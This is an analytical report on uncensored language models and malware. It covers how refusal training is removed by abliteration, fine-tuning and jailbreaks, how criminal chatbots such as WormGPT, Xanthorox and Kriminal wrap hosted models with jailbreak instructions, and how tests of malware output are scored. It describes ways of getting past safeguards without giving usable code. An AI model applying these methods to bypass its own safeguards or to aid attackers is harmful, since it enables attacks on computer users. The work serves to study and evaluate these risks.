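# Malware help from uncensored language models: what testers obtained, how much effort it took, and how the original models compare

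## What an uncensored model is and how tests of malware help are scored

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, in reply to written requests. Most developers train their models to refuse requests for malware, which is software written to harm, spy on or extort computer users. An uncensored model rarely or never refuses requests, either because someone altered it after its release or because its makers trained it that way. Journalists, security firms, academics and government bodies have asked such models for malware and published the output. Their results are hard to compare because "the model helped" can mean that it wrote a general paragraph about viruses or that it produced a working program that locks a disk.

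A hosted model runs only on its provider's servers, where the provider can filter requests, log them and cut off a customer. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output), run the model privately and change it. The term "guardrails" covers every measure against misuse, from trained refusals to the filters and account checks around a hosted model.

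### How a model learns to refuse

A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text, from which it learns language, facts and programming. At this stage it has no consistent habit of refusing requests. A second round of training turns it into an assistant. People write or rate example answers, and the training uses these to adjust the model's weights until it follows ordinary instructions and refuses requests the developer prohibits. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, published in May 2026, describes "legions of workers" who teach models when and how to refuse. This training adds a tendency to refuse without removing the model's programming knowledge.

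The tendency to refuse can be shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, where a phrase like "I can't help with that" would appear. A model without safety training scored about as safe as a safety-trained one once it was made to favour such openings. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' safety training as shallow in this sense.

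A model that stops refusing may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but answer anyway. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested which of the two happens in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 retrained versions of eight chat models, using only harmless data such as general instructions and maths problems. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests answered was at least 10 percentage points higher than in the original model, and the most compliant version answered 91.7 percent. The team had already fitted a simple classifier to each original model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and they applied it unchanged to the retrained versions.

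At the end of the request, it still sorted the two almost perfectly in all 138. At the last step before the answer begins, harmful requests had drifted towards the harmless side, and they had drifted furthest where refusals had fallen most. The information was still there, and the link from it to a refusal had weakened. (The classifier detects what a model's internal activity carries, which may differ from what the model uses, and the largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters.)

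Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on whether removing safeguards changes a model's knowledge of how to cause harm, as distinct from its ability to recognise harm. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, they removed the safeguards from models in two open-weight families, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security hardly changed, but willingness to answer dangerous questions rose sharply. The original Llama-3 models mostly answered fewer than 5 percent of openly dangerous biology questions, while the modified ones answered up to 95 percent.

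### Three meanings of "uncensored"

People use the word for three different things, and a test result means something different for each.

One is a retrained model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, describes two ways to make one. Some makers train a model on harmful material, which makes it better at producing more. Others train it on ordinary data from which they have deleted every refusal. Retraining takes data and computing time, and it can damage the model. When Dombrowski and colleagues retrained the Llama-3 models, the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models.

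Another is an abliterated model, whose weights have been edited to suppress its tendency to refuse, without retraining. The method is based on a finding in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). A model's internal activity at any moment is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern in which many of the numbers shift together. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found, in each, one direction on which refusal largely depended. Suppressing it stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones too, including a question about the benefits of yoga that one model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

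Someone with access to the weights can therefore switch off most safety refusals and leave nearly everything else in place. The edited version of the largest Llama-3 model in the study scored 79.8 on a broad test of knowledge, against 79.9 for the original. Scores on a test about common falsehoods fell consistently, by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of editing a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. By May 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, according to NPR. Customers of a hosted model cannot edit it this way because the weights stay with the provider.

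The idea that a single direction controls refusal now looks too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons, such as being dangerous, incomplete or beyond what the model can do. The directions differed, some of them sharply, but strengthening any one of them raised refusals in much the same way. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two further results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

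Even so, suppressing the safety direction removed most safety refusals in the tests by Joad and colleagues. The edited models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities, so when an abliterated model refuses a request in a test, its safety training may not be the reason.

The third meaning is an ordinary model used with a jailbreak, which is wording that gets the model to answer what it was trained to refuse. The model itself doesn't change, and the effect lasts only as long as the wording works. Some chatbots on criminal forums are renamed commercial models. In 2025, the security firm Forescout tried one that refused, on safety grounds, to write an exploit.

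Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, reran a published jailbreak with a claimed success rate of 43 percent against GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. In two further experiments, jailbreaks reduced the models' ability to answer. A poor answer from a jailbroken model is therefore weak evidence about what the same model could do with its refusals edited out.

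### What testers ask for

The requests in the public tests fall mostly into a few familiar types.

- Phishing pages are imitation websites, usually login pages, that trick people into handing over passwords.
- Data-stealing code, or an "infostealer", collects saved passwords, files or payment details and sends them to the attacker.
- A keylogger records what the victim types.
- Ransomware encrypts the victim's files and demands money for the key.
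- An exploit uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow.

There is no standard test for malware help from language models. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed 13 public collections of malicious-code requests, which ranged from 100 to 12,662 items and had no common list of malware types. They concluded that refusal rates from different collections are not comparable.

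Many collections of test requests mix requests for a program with requests for an explanation. "Write a keylogger" and "explain how keyloggers work" each count as one harmful request, though only the first can produce something ready to run. A companion work, *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), used a panel of five language models to sort 6,675 requests from eight collections and found that 4,748 asked for code and 1,923 for knowledge. The mix can affect how strict a model looks, because models treat the two kinds of request differently. Young and Moody's review cites their own unpublished test, in which 13 coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but wrote the matching code much more often. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models.

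### Four levels of evidence

Published claims about malware help become easier to compare once each has a place on a scale.

1. The model answered. It produced something other than a refusal, of whatever quality.
2. The answer was code. The model wrote a program, or part of one, instead of describing it.
3. The code worked. Someone ran it in a controlled setting and saw it do the harmful thing.
4. An attacker used it. Evidence from a real incident ties the model's output to the attack.

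A claim belongs at the highest level that someone has documented. Ransomware that looks convincing in a screenshot stays at level 2 until someone runs the code. Appearance is a poor guide, and Forescout warns that the confident tone of wrong answers can mislead inexperienced attackers, who are the most likely to rely on them.

Success rates fall as the scoring standard gets stricter. In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) put malicious requests to coding assistants built on seven models. The assistants complied with 61 percent of the requests, gave harmful output for 58 percent, wrote valid code for 52 percent and produced programs that ran without errors for 27 percent.

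Running without errors is not enough to reach level 3, because a program can do that without causing harm. The defence project *ORCAGen* (2026) applied a stricter test, which required keyloggers, infostealers and ransomware to compile, run and reproduce the malicious behaviour the researchers had asked for. Some models passed, though reliability varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a hosted original model, produced no malware because of its safety restrictions, so the researchers tested it only on the defensive half of the task, using samples from GPT-5.5, another hosted model.

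Level 4 evidence has to come from investigators or from providers who can read their own logs, because no laboratory can produce it. The developer of an open-weight model has no logs to read when people run the model on their own machines.

Even working code doesn't establish uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the other resources they already have. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose test questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A model that scores highly on them has shown that it is willing and competent, but it has saved the user perhaps an hour.

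### Compliance rate and safety gap

Most tests report the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. It measures only level 1.

Even at that level, the count depends on the scoring method. The crudest method searches each answer for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as compliance. Souly and colleagues compared several automatic methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers, on a scale from 0 (no help to an attacker) to 1 (full help). The phrase search rated answers 0.48 too high on average. Their own method gives refusals a zero and grades every other answer on how specific and convincing it is. Its average error was about 0.01.

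The safety gap is the modified model's compliance rate minus the original's, and it is a sound measure of how much the modification reduced refusals. For example, if an original model answers 5 of 100 malware requests and an abliterated version answers 98 of the same requests, the safety gap is 93 percentage points.

The gap is 93 points whether 60 of the 98 answers are working programs or all 98 are broken code and vague advice, because the subtraction only counts answers. If the original model's 5 answers all worked and none of the 98 did, the uncensored model would be less useful to a criminal than the original, despite its higher score.

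Dombrowski and colleagues partly address this problem with a measure they call the "safety gap." They multiply each model's compliance rate by its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, then subtract the original model's result from the uncensored model's. If both models in the invented pair had an accuracy of 55 percent, about what the smallest Llama-3 model scored in biology, the gap would be 0.93 × 0.55, or 0.51. At 85 percent, the largest model's score, it would be 0.79, so the same 93-point difference in compliance counts for more when the models are more accurate. Dombrowski and colleagues call the product a proxy, and it is a weak one for malware, because picking the right answer from four options is very different from writing a program that runs.

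Forescout's tests show the difference between a model's willingness to write an exploit and its ability to do so. Between February and April 2025, Forescout asked 16 open-weight models, at least six of them uncensored, to write an exploit for a simple, deliberately flawed program. The testers had worded the task to avoid refusals, and only one model refused, so the compliance rate was 94 percent. None of the models produced a working exploit, although four produced correct fragments that an expert might have assembled. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that a year later Forescout tested 50 commercial, open-source and underground models, and half could produce working exploits on their own. The compliance rate could not have shown that change, because it was already near its maximum in 2025.

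## Chatbots sold to criminals, from WormGPT to Luciferus

Running an uncensored model privately takes a capable computer and some patience with technical setup. Since 2023, sellers on criminal forums have offered paid chatbots that are easier to use and supposedly refuse nothing. Security firms and academics have gained access to many of these services. Most of their reports reach level 2 on the scale of evidence, meaning that the chatbot wrote malicious code but nobody ran it. Several reports also identify the underlying model, which was often a safety-trained model from a well-known company.

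### WormGPT

WormGPT, one of the first widely known chatbots for criminals, went on sale in June 2023. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) gives the price as €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and about €5,000 for a private installation. The developer, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told Krebs on Security (2023) that roughly 200 customers had paid.

WormGPT was built on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI developed in 2021. WormGPT's developer claimed to have trained the model further on malware-related data, which he kept secret.

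In July 2023 the security firm SlashNext asked WormGPT for an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and found the result "remarkably persuasive". Buyers had only the developer's claims about the malware WormGPT wrote. He told one forum member that it was 99 percent sure to get past most antivirus programs, and Krebs on Security reports no test of that claim.

The developer told Krebs on Security that by August he had blocked requests about ransomware, financial crime, murder, kidnapping, drug trafficking and child sexual abuse material, and was working on blocking invoice fraud. He wanted people to see WormGPT as "uncensored" rather than criminal, though he was still advertising its malware on forums. He conceded that it differed from other uncensored models, and from jailbroken ChatGPT, only in the size of its dataset.

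WormGPT closed on 8 August 2023, the day the Krebs article appeared, and its makers blamed media attention. Researchers at Indiana University later traced $28,325 in payments to two of its cryptocurrency addresses. The payments began on 20 July and continued until 12 September, five weeks after WormGPT closed.

### The 212 malicious services of 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied the wider market that grew up around WormGPT. The researchers searched 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums and found 14 commercial services. They added 198 free chatbots that people had built on two public platforms for AI apps, for a total of 212.

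Eight models powered the services and chatbots that Lin and colleagues could trace. Four came from OpenAI: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two older models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003. Two were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the other two were modified open-weight models derived from Meta's Llama family. The team classes the two Davinci models as uncensored because they did not filter harmful content, but both ran on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could switch them off.

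The team bought seven of the 14 commercial services and got two more as free samples. They then took 31 malicious requests from the sellers' advertisements and gave each one to all nine services three times. For requests that called for malicious code, they checked whether the answer contained code that compiled, meaning it had no errors that would stop it from starting. The results below cover the seven services with a price in dollars and an identified model.

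| Service | Price | Model underneath | Answers with code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% |
| Evil-GPT | $10, paid once | Davinci-003 | 57% |
| WolfGPT | $150, paid once | Davinci-002 | 52% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Uncensored version of Llama 2 | 21% |
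| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% |

Neither price nor the underlying model predicted quality. Three services sold access to GPT-3.5, yet their results ranged from 5 to 67 percent. Much of that gap came from answers that contained no usable code. Only 14 percent of XXXGPT's answers contained code in the requested form, compared with 78 percent of EscapeGPT's.

Two security professionals examined 30 code samples that had compiled and escaped detection by VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many antivirus programs. They judged 26 of the 30 malicious. The samples included code for deleting files and stealing browser cookies.

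The team tested exploits further by running them. They asked the nine services to write exploits for two known flaws in an open-source program, then tried them on a vulnerable copy. The services wrote 50, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Only five of the 22 contained the right type of attack. Most of the other 17 printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it.

The team then tried 39 exploits, including some written for a third flaw, on a training site with deliberately simple weaknesses. Seven worked, which puts them at level 3, though the targets were far easier than real ones. All seven came from XXXGPT and BadGPT, which are near the bottom of the table. Both services ran on GPT-3.5, so every working exploit came from a model with refusal training.

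The phishing material was also weak. The team showed 83 people a mix of genuine messages, ordinary phishing emails and phishing emails from the malicious services. The participants recognised 78 percent of the services' emails as phishing, compared with 69 percent of the ordinary phishing emails. The figures for phishing websites were 73 and 58 percent. The participants saw no sender addresses or web links, which often reveal a fraud in real life.

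### New products under the WormGPT name

Two unrelated chatbots went on sale as "WormGPT" after the original service ended, one in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Simonovich, a researcher at the network security company Cato Networks, gained access to both. Each wrote a phishing email and a script for collecting passwords from a Windows computer. Simonovich does not report trying to run either script.

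The newer chatbot was a wrapper for Grok, xAI's hosted model. It passed customers' requests to Grok and sold them the answers. Its operator added standing instructions that gave Grok a criminal persona and told it to bypass its guardrails.

The older one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Its hidden instructions named Mixtral, and technical details in its output matched Mixtral's design. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* groups both as jailbroken models, but anyone can run Mixtral without Mistral AI's servers, whereas the Grok wrapper needed a connection to xAI.

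A third successor, WormGPT 4, appeared in September 2025 at $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for lifetime access. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, asked it for a program to lock all the PDF files on a Windows computer. It supplied one at once, along with a ransom note. Unit 42 calls the program "functional" but doesn't describe running it, so the result stays at level 2. The sellers would neither confirm nor deny that they were jailbreaking someone else's model.

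Unit 42 also tested KawaiiGPT, a free tool that its researchers set up in less than five minutes. It produced a phishing email, a ransom note, a script for stealing saved emails and another for running commands on a second computer in the same network. Unit 42 describes the code as simple and, again, does not report running it. KawaiiGPT's developer claims to have built a custom model, but Unit 42 could not confirm this.

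### Xanthorox

Xanthorox, which its developer announced in October 2024, was more expensive, at $300 a month or $2,500 a year for a package with extra features. The developer also made larger claims, saying that it used purpose-built models on its own servers and did not depend on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

For *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo of the security company Trend Micro tested the Xanthorox chatbot as a criminal customer might. They asked it for a program that would load and run a hidden payload, and for a tool that would disguise code to make it harder to read. They judged both answers readable, well commented and effective, and said the first did precisely what they had asked, but they do not describe running either one. They note that mainstream chatbots refuse such requests, though they report no side-by-side comparison.

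The testers wrote their requests as specialists would. For the first program, they listed the techniques it should use and avoid, which a beginner would not have known to do. The test therefore shows that Xanthorox could follow an expert's specification, but not what it would have produced from a novice's vague request.

In other areas, Xanthorox fell short of its advertising. Turning on internet access only produced an error message. The service could not provide information about fairly recent software flaws or any stolen data. Its terms of service banned phishing sites, so the researchers did not ask for one. They could not get access to another version, which supposedly turned a plain request into a finished malicious program, and saw only the seller's demonstration video.

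Xanthorox's claim of independence was also false. The researchers easily obtained its standing instructions, which were largely a jailbreak, and found no sign of extra training on hacking. They wondered why a model under its owner's full control would need a jailbreak. When they asked Xanthorox, its reply named Google's Gemini Pro as the model it ran on. A chatbot's statement about itself is weak evidence, but Google investigated and confirmed that Xanthorox had been using Google's models in violation of the company's rules.

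### Three services from August 2026

The newest services are cheaper. In August 2026, Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT для плохих парней*, reported that one, MessiahGPT, cost eight dollars a month. Ticong (2026), in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*, relays a warning from the security company Trellix about how the sellers market it. These are advertising claims, which don't establish what a customer receives.

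Kriminal became more widely known the same week. It cost $12.99 to $99 a month, or ten cents a message, and its seller told forum users that it was not a jailbreak around another company's model. ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes, examined the code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor's browser. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the code listed Kriminal's suppliers, with Grok as the main engine for all conversations. Other models, including Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large, handled specialised tasks through an intermediary.

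Kriminal also named Grok when the researchers asked it to drop its persona, and it output standing instructions designed to remove Grok's restrictions. The site also offered Claude for long documents, but SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* calls this link less certain. The code did not show how Kriminal accessed Claude, and the chatbot did not confirm the link.

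ThreatDown's findings cover what Kriminal is made of but include no test of its malware, so there is no evidence on whether its output works. The seller reports 18,400 messages from 2,300 active users, an average of eight each, which suggests light use.

Luciferus followed a few days later, on 24 August. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security company Sophos. The forum advertisement offered three subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the service's own website listed three under different names at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. Sophos had no explanation for the difference.

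Sophos used the cheapest Luciferus subscription to ask for a simple remote access trojan, malware that lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. The chatbot replied in Russian with an explanation of how the program worked, followed by the source code. The researchers did not run the code and concluded only that the service answers direct requests for malware, as its seller promises.

The seller claims that Luciferus runs on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify this, and suspects with low confidence that it actually runs on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If so, Luciferus is closer to the original WormGPT than to Kriminal, because its operator can run the model without anyone's continuing permission.

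### Who can switch these services off

These chatbots are all sold as "uncensored", but the company that made the underlying model can act against only some of them. If a service depends on a hosted model, the provider can cut off its access or change the model so that the jailbreak stops working. The developer can't do either when the service runs on a downloaded copy.

A provider can shut down criminal services by withdrawing the models they run on, and OpenAI apparently did so without targeting criminals. When it retired the two Davinci models on 4 January 2024, three of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had tested stopped working: WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT. Malware that contacts a hosted model while it runs also depends on the provider keeping that model available.

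Dependence on a provider also limits what a seller can offer. Sancho and colleagues suspect that Xanthorox lacked internet access because visits to malicious websites might have alerted Google. Fear of alerting Google would also explain why its developer hid the connection to Gemini.

Detection doesn't always end a service, though. Google confirmed the misuse to Trend Micro but didn't say that it had blocked it. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a market overview that the security company last updated in June, still lists Xanthorox and its prices.

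Sellers can replace a closed account by buying stolen or resold access. Rapid7 describes forum advertisements for hijacked AI accounts and for API keys, the codes that let a program use a hosted model at the account holder's expense. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports similar offers for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. A seller can also switch to another model, and Kriminal already had several connected.

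ThreatDown argues that such an arrangement is hard to shut down because each supplier sees only its own part. The payment company and the network company, for example, don't see what the customer asked for. This fairly describes most of the suppliers, but xAI receives the requests themselves. If it closed the account behind Kriminal's main engine, most of Kriminal's answers would stop until the seller found a substitute.

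A downloaded model has no such account to close. Markovic presents this as the selling point of Luciferus, because jailbreaks of ChatGPT or Claude fail once the provider fixes them, while a model without safeguards keeps working. The operator still needs computers, a payment system and customers, and could lose any of them. The original WormGPT ran on an open-weight model but shut down because of publicity.

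### Fraud on the buyers

Some of these products may never have existed in working form. Cisco's security research group, Talos, tried to obtain FraudGPT, which its seller advertised as a tool for writing undetectable malware, building phishing pages and checking stolen cards. After long negotiations, the seller gave Talos a username and password that did not work. He then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for a program that would get past the login page. Talos concluded that he had no product, and other buyers reported that he had cheated them in the same way.

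Lin and colleagues had a similar experience when they paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and a third service, BLACKHATGPT. The websites promised to send access automatically once a payment cleared, but nothing arrived from any of the three. The sellers of WormGPT and BLACKHATGPT still had storefronts online in June 2024, ten months after WormGPT's announced closure.

These accounts are hard to reconcile with Rapid7's description of FraudGPT as a lasting favourite that criminals use to organise whole frauds. Rapid7 does not report buying or testing it. The name may now cover several products, as "WormGPT" does, and Rapid7 says the current versions are mostly wrappers around jailbroken commercial models. It dismisses many smaller brands as short-lived relabelling or "scam-of-the-month" offers.

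More often the customer gets something but pays too much for it. On 1 December 2026, the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti reported that dark-web sellers were passing off language models as special hacking AI. Its article *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) cites experts who said the buyers were overpaying for ordinary safe models.

Talos sees the fraud as one reason many criminals prefer to jailbreak mainstream chatbots themselves. Others build their own chatbots. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues found experienced forum members teaching newcomers to assemble cheap alternatives to WormGPT and FraudGPT from open-weight models.

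### Whether beginners can write malware with them

Security companies often say these services let unskilled people commit cybercrime. Unit 42 writes that WormGPT 4 lets "even novice attackers" launch operations that once needed knowledgeable hackers. ThreatDown makes a similar claim about Kriminal, and Sophos does about Luciferus. All three companies sell protection against such attacks. The evidence Unit 42 and Sophos published consists of code that their own experts obtained but did not run, and ThreatDown's evidence includes no malware from Kriminal.

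Even if the code works, it is only part of an attack. Unit 42 says that KawaiiGPT's ransom notes and payment instructions let the user concentrate on breaking into the target. Breaking in is likely to be the hard part for a novice.

Lin and colleagues argue that the low price of these chatbots is a reason for concern. The most expensive service they found cost $199 a month, while a ready-made computer worm sold for $399. This comparison makes the chatbots look like better value than they are, because the worm's buyer gets a finished program while a subscriber gets attempts at one. In several of the services they tested, most of those attempts did not compile.

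The most direct evidence on beginners comes from their posts on criminal forums. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) selected 97,895 AI-related threads from a Cambridge University archive of such forums, dating from November 2022 to December 2025, and analysed about 3,200 of them closely. They found great curiosity about the services they call "Dark AI" and many requests for free access, but no significant evidence of beginners using these services successfully, either to learn or to make working tools.

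Users complained that the chatbots did not write usable code without a lot of expert guidance. Beginners on the forums also had little reason to persist, because ready-made scripts were already available, some of them free. Interest in these chatbots fell after early 2024 as people turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. That also became frustrating, because by late 2024 a jailbreak usually worked for only a few days or a week. Jailbreaks for downloaded models kept working, but users found those models slower and much less capable. Hughes and colleagues take this as good evidence that guardrails make large-scale criminal use harder for beginners.

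Forum posts are incomplete evidence, because people who succeed may keep quiet and professional gangs do not discuss their work on open forums. Hughes and colleagues reply that a reliable method would bring its author status and customers, so if success were common, more signs of it should have surfaced. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on one dark-web forum, found 109 mentions of WormGPT, FraudGPT and similar names, but this count shows only that people talk about the services, not that they use them successfully.

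A more serious limit of the older tests is their age. A wrapper is about as capable as the model behind it, and the exploits that failed in Lin and colleagues' laboratory were written by models from 2023. Forescout's tests showed that models have since become much better at writing exploits. A service built on a current model might do far better than BadGPT or WolfGPT did, but nobody has published a comparable test of Kriminal or Luciferus.

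Hughes and colleagues extended their forum data to 10 July 2026, which covers part of this period. From January, forum members took up Claude in large numbers, as programmers elsewhere were doing, and used it overwhelmingly to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Newcomers still complained that they could not get anything useful out of AI tools without expertise. Obvious scams also became more common, and many now offered fake access to Claude.

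## The Financial Times and Alice tests of modified Gemma and Llama models

Free software can remove the refusals from an open-weight model on a home computer, so nobody has to buy an uncensored chatbot on a criminal forum. In spring 2026 the AI security company Alice and the Financial Times (FT) published tests of models modified in this way. Alice gave each model the same 110 requests before and after the change and counted how many it answered. The FT reported how little effort the change took and gave a few examples of what modified models would do. One example was code for stealing card details, which some later articles described as working malware.

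### Alice's comparison of six models

In *One Pass to Break Them All*, Orr (2026), co-founder and chief technology officer of Alice, tested five safety-trained open-weight models from five developers. The control was a version of Llama 3.1 that independent developers had already retrained to remove its safety restrictions. Orr abliterated all six models with the same free tool.

The requests covered six kinds of harm. There were 20 requests each for malware, phishing, biological weapons, chemical weapons and violent extremism, and 10 for child exploitation. The malware requests were for programs such as ransomware, keyloggers and remote-control software, and the phishing requests were for fake login pages and kits for collecting passwords.

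| Original model | Developer | Parameters | Answered before (of 110) | Answered after (of 110) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | 30 billion | 0 | 110 |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 12 billion | 4 | 106 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 8 billion | 5 | 109 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral AI | 24 billion | 11 | 108 |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 8 billion | 12 | 106 |
| Retrained Llama 3.1 (control) | Independent developers | 8 billion | 63 | 107 |

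The five safety-trained models answered 5.8 percent of the requests before modification and 98 percent after. Nemotron changed most, from refusing everything to answering everything. Orr concludes that how strongly a model originally refused did not predict how it behaved afterwards. But five models are too few to settle this, and all five ended up between 96 and 100 percent, so there was almost no difference to predict.

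The control model's makers had trained it to be uncensored, yet it failed to answer 47 of the 110 requests until Orr abliterated it as well. Orr counted partial and watered-down answers as refusals, so some of those 47 may have been weak answers.

### The malware and phishing results

After modification, the six models answered all 120 malware requests and all 120 phishing requests. The 14 requests that still failed were in other categories.

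Orr gives the category results only for all six models together, which makes the original models' behaviour harder to determine. Before modification, the six answered 32 of the 120 malware requests and 14 of the 120 phishing requests. Both counts include answers from the control, which was uncensored from the start.

The totals still limit how many malware requests the five safety-trained models could have answered. The control received 20 malware requests, so it gave at most 20 of the 32 malware answers. The other five models therefore answered between 12 and 32 of their 100 malware requests. Across all six categories, those five answered 32 of 550 requests, so they answered at most 20 of the 450 requests that did not concern malware. That is at most 4.4 percent, compared with at least 12 percent of the malware requests.

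The original models were thus least strict about malware. Nemotron refused all 20 of its malware requests, so the other four models must have answered at least 15 percent of theirs. Orr suggests that requests for malicious code resemble requests for legitimate security tools. In an unpublished test that fits this pattern, Young and Moody found that coding models wrote harmful code more readily than they explained it.

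Abliteration made less difference for malware than for requests overall. The safety gap for the five models was 92 percentage points over all requests, but between 68 and 88 points for malware.

*Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), Alice's public summary of the work, says that the original models "consistently refused" dangerous requests in every category. It describes a comparison of six models but doesn't mention that one of them was already uncensored.

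### Whether the code worked

In the full report, a malware answer counted only if it contained "functional code", and a phishing answer had to contain a web page ready to put online. This standard may be less demanding than it looks, because "functional" was judged from the text of the answers. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored all 1,320 answers, and Alice then audited the scores by hand. The report does not say how often a person overruled the model, and it describes no test in which anyone ran the code.

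Orr lists as a limitation that the study measured whether the models complied, not whether their output was correct or useful in practice. The malware result is therefore at level 2 on the scale of evidence.

The limit on answer length is another reason to doubt that all 120 programs were functional in the ordinary sense. Alice cut off every answer at 512 tokens (words or word fragments), which is enough for perhaps 50 lines of code, or fewer if the answer begins with an explanation or a warning. A simple keylogger can be that short. But the 20 requests included software that hides deep in an operating system and software that controls a network of infected computers, and both usually run much longer. An unfinished program could still show that the model complied with the request, but nobody could run it without finishing it. The report does not explain how unfinished programs were scored.

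An answer of 512 tokens is plenty to show whether a model will refuse, but testing whether it can write malware requires the whole program and a computer to run it on. Many answers that are not refusals can still fail to produce working malware, as happened in the tests by Saha and colleagues.

Alice also did not test the models' programming ability before and after the modification. The report describes abliteration as removing refusals without degrading other abilities, and the small losses that Arditi and colleagues measured support this for general knowledge. A model that had become slightly worse at programming would have scored just as well in Alice's test if its answers still looked right to the model that judged them.

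According to the report, the modified models often warned that a request was dangerous, or labelled the answer as educational, before supplying what the user had asked for. This closely fits earlier research by Cao and colleagues, who found a similar split between recognising harm and refusing inside retrained models.

### What 20 requests can establish

A score of 20 out of 20 rules out only refusal rates above roughly 14 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard. If a modified model would refuse a share *p* of all malware requests, the chance that it refuses none of *n* requests picked at random is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a refusal rate of 14 percent and 20 requests, that chance is 0.86²⁰, or about 5 percent.

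The same calculation gives a limit of about 2.7 percent for Nemotron's perfect score on all 110 requests. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of requests, gives 15 percent for 20 requests and 2.7 percent for 110.

All six models received the same 20 requests, so their 120 successes out of 120 are not independent results and do not lower the limit to 2.5 percent. If those 20 requests left out a kind of malware request that modified models still refuse, all six tests would have missed it. Testing several models shows that the result does not depend on one developer's training, but showing that it holds for malware in general would require more requests.

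The calculation also assumes that the requests were a random sample of everything a criminal might ask. Alice wrote them itself, and the report prints only eight of the 110, so the 14 percent limit is a minimum for the uncertainty. Each model answered each request only once, with settings fixed so that the same request would always produce the same answer. Ordinary chatbots vary their answers, and a user whose first request fails can try again.

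The drop from near-total refusal to near-total compliance is far too large to be due to chance in sampling, so the tests give little reason to think that modified models often refuse malware requests. The results don't show that such models never refuse. They also don't show how much working malware the models produced, since nobody counted how many of the 120 programs ran.

### How the wording affects the comparison

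Alice worded its requests as bluntly as possible and avoided research questions and hypothetical scenarios. This makes refusals easy to recognise, but it also shows the original models at their strictest, because requests with an obviously criminal purpose are the easiest to refuse.

*Guardrails Under Test* (2026) reports a pilot test in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The requests concerned terrorism, not malware. The models complied with 17 percent of requests when the stated reason was an intention to cause harm, and with 42 percent when the testers changed the reason to research but kept the technical content the same.

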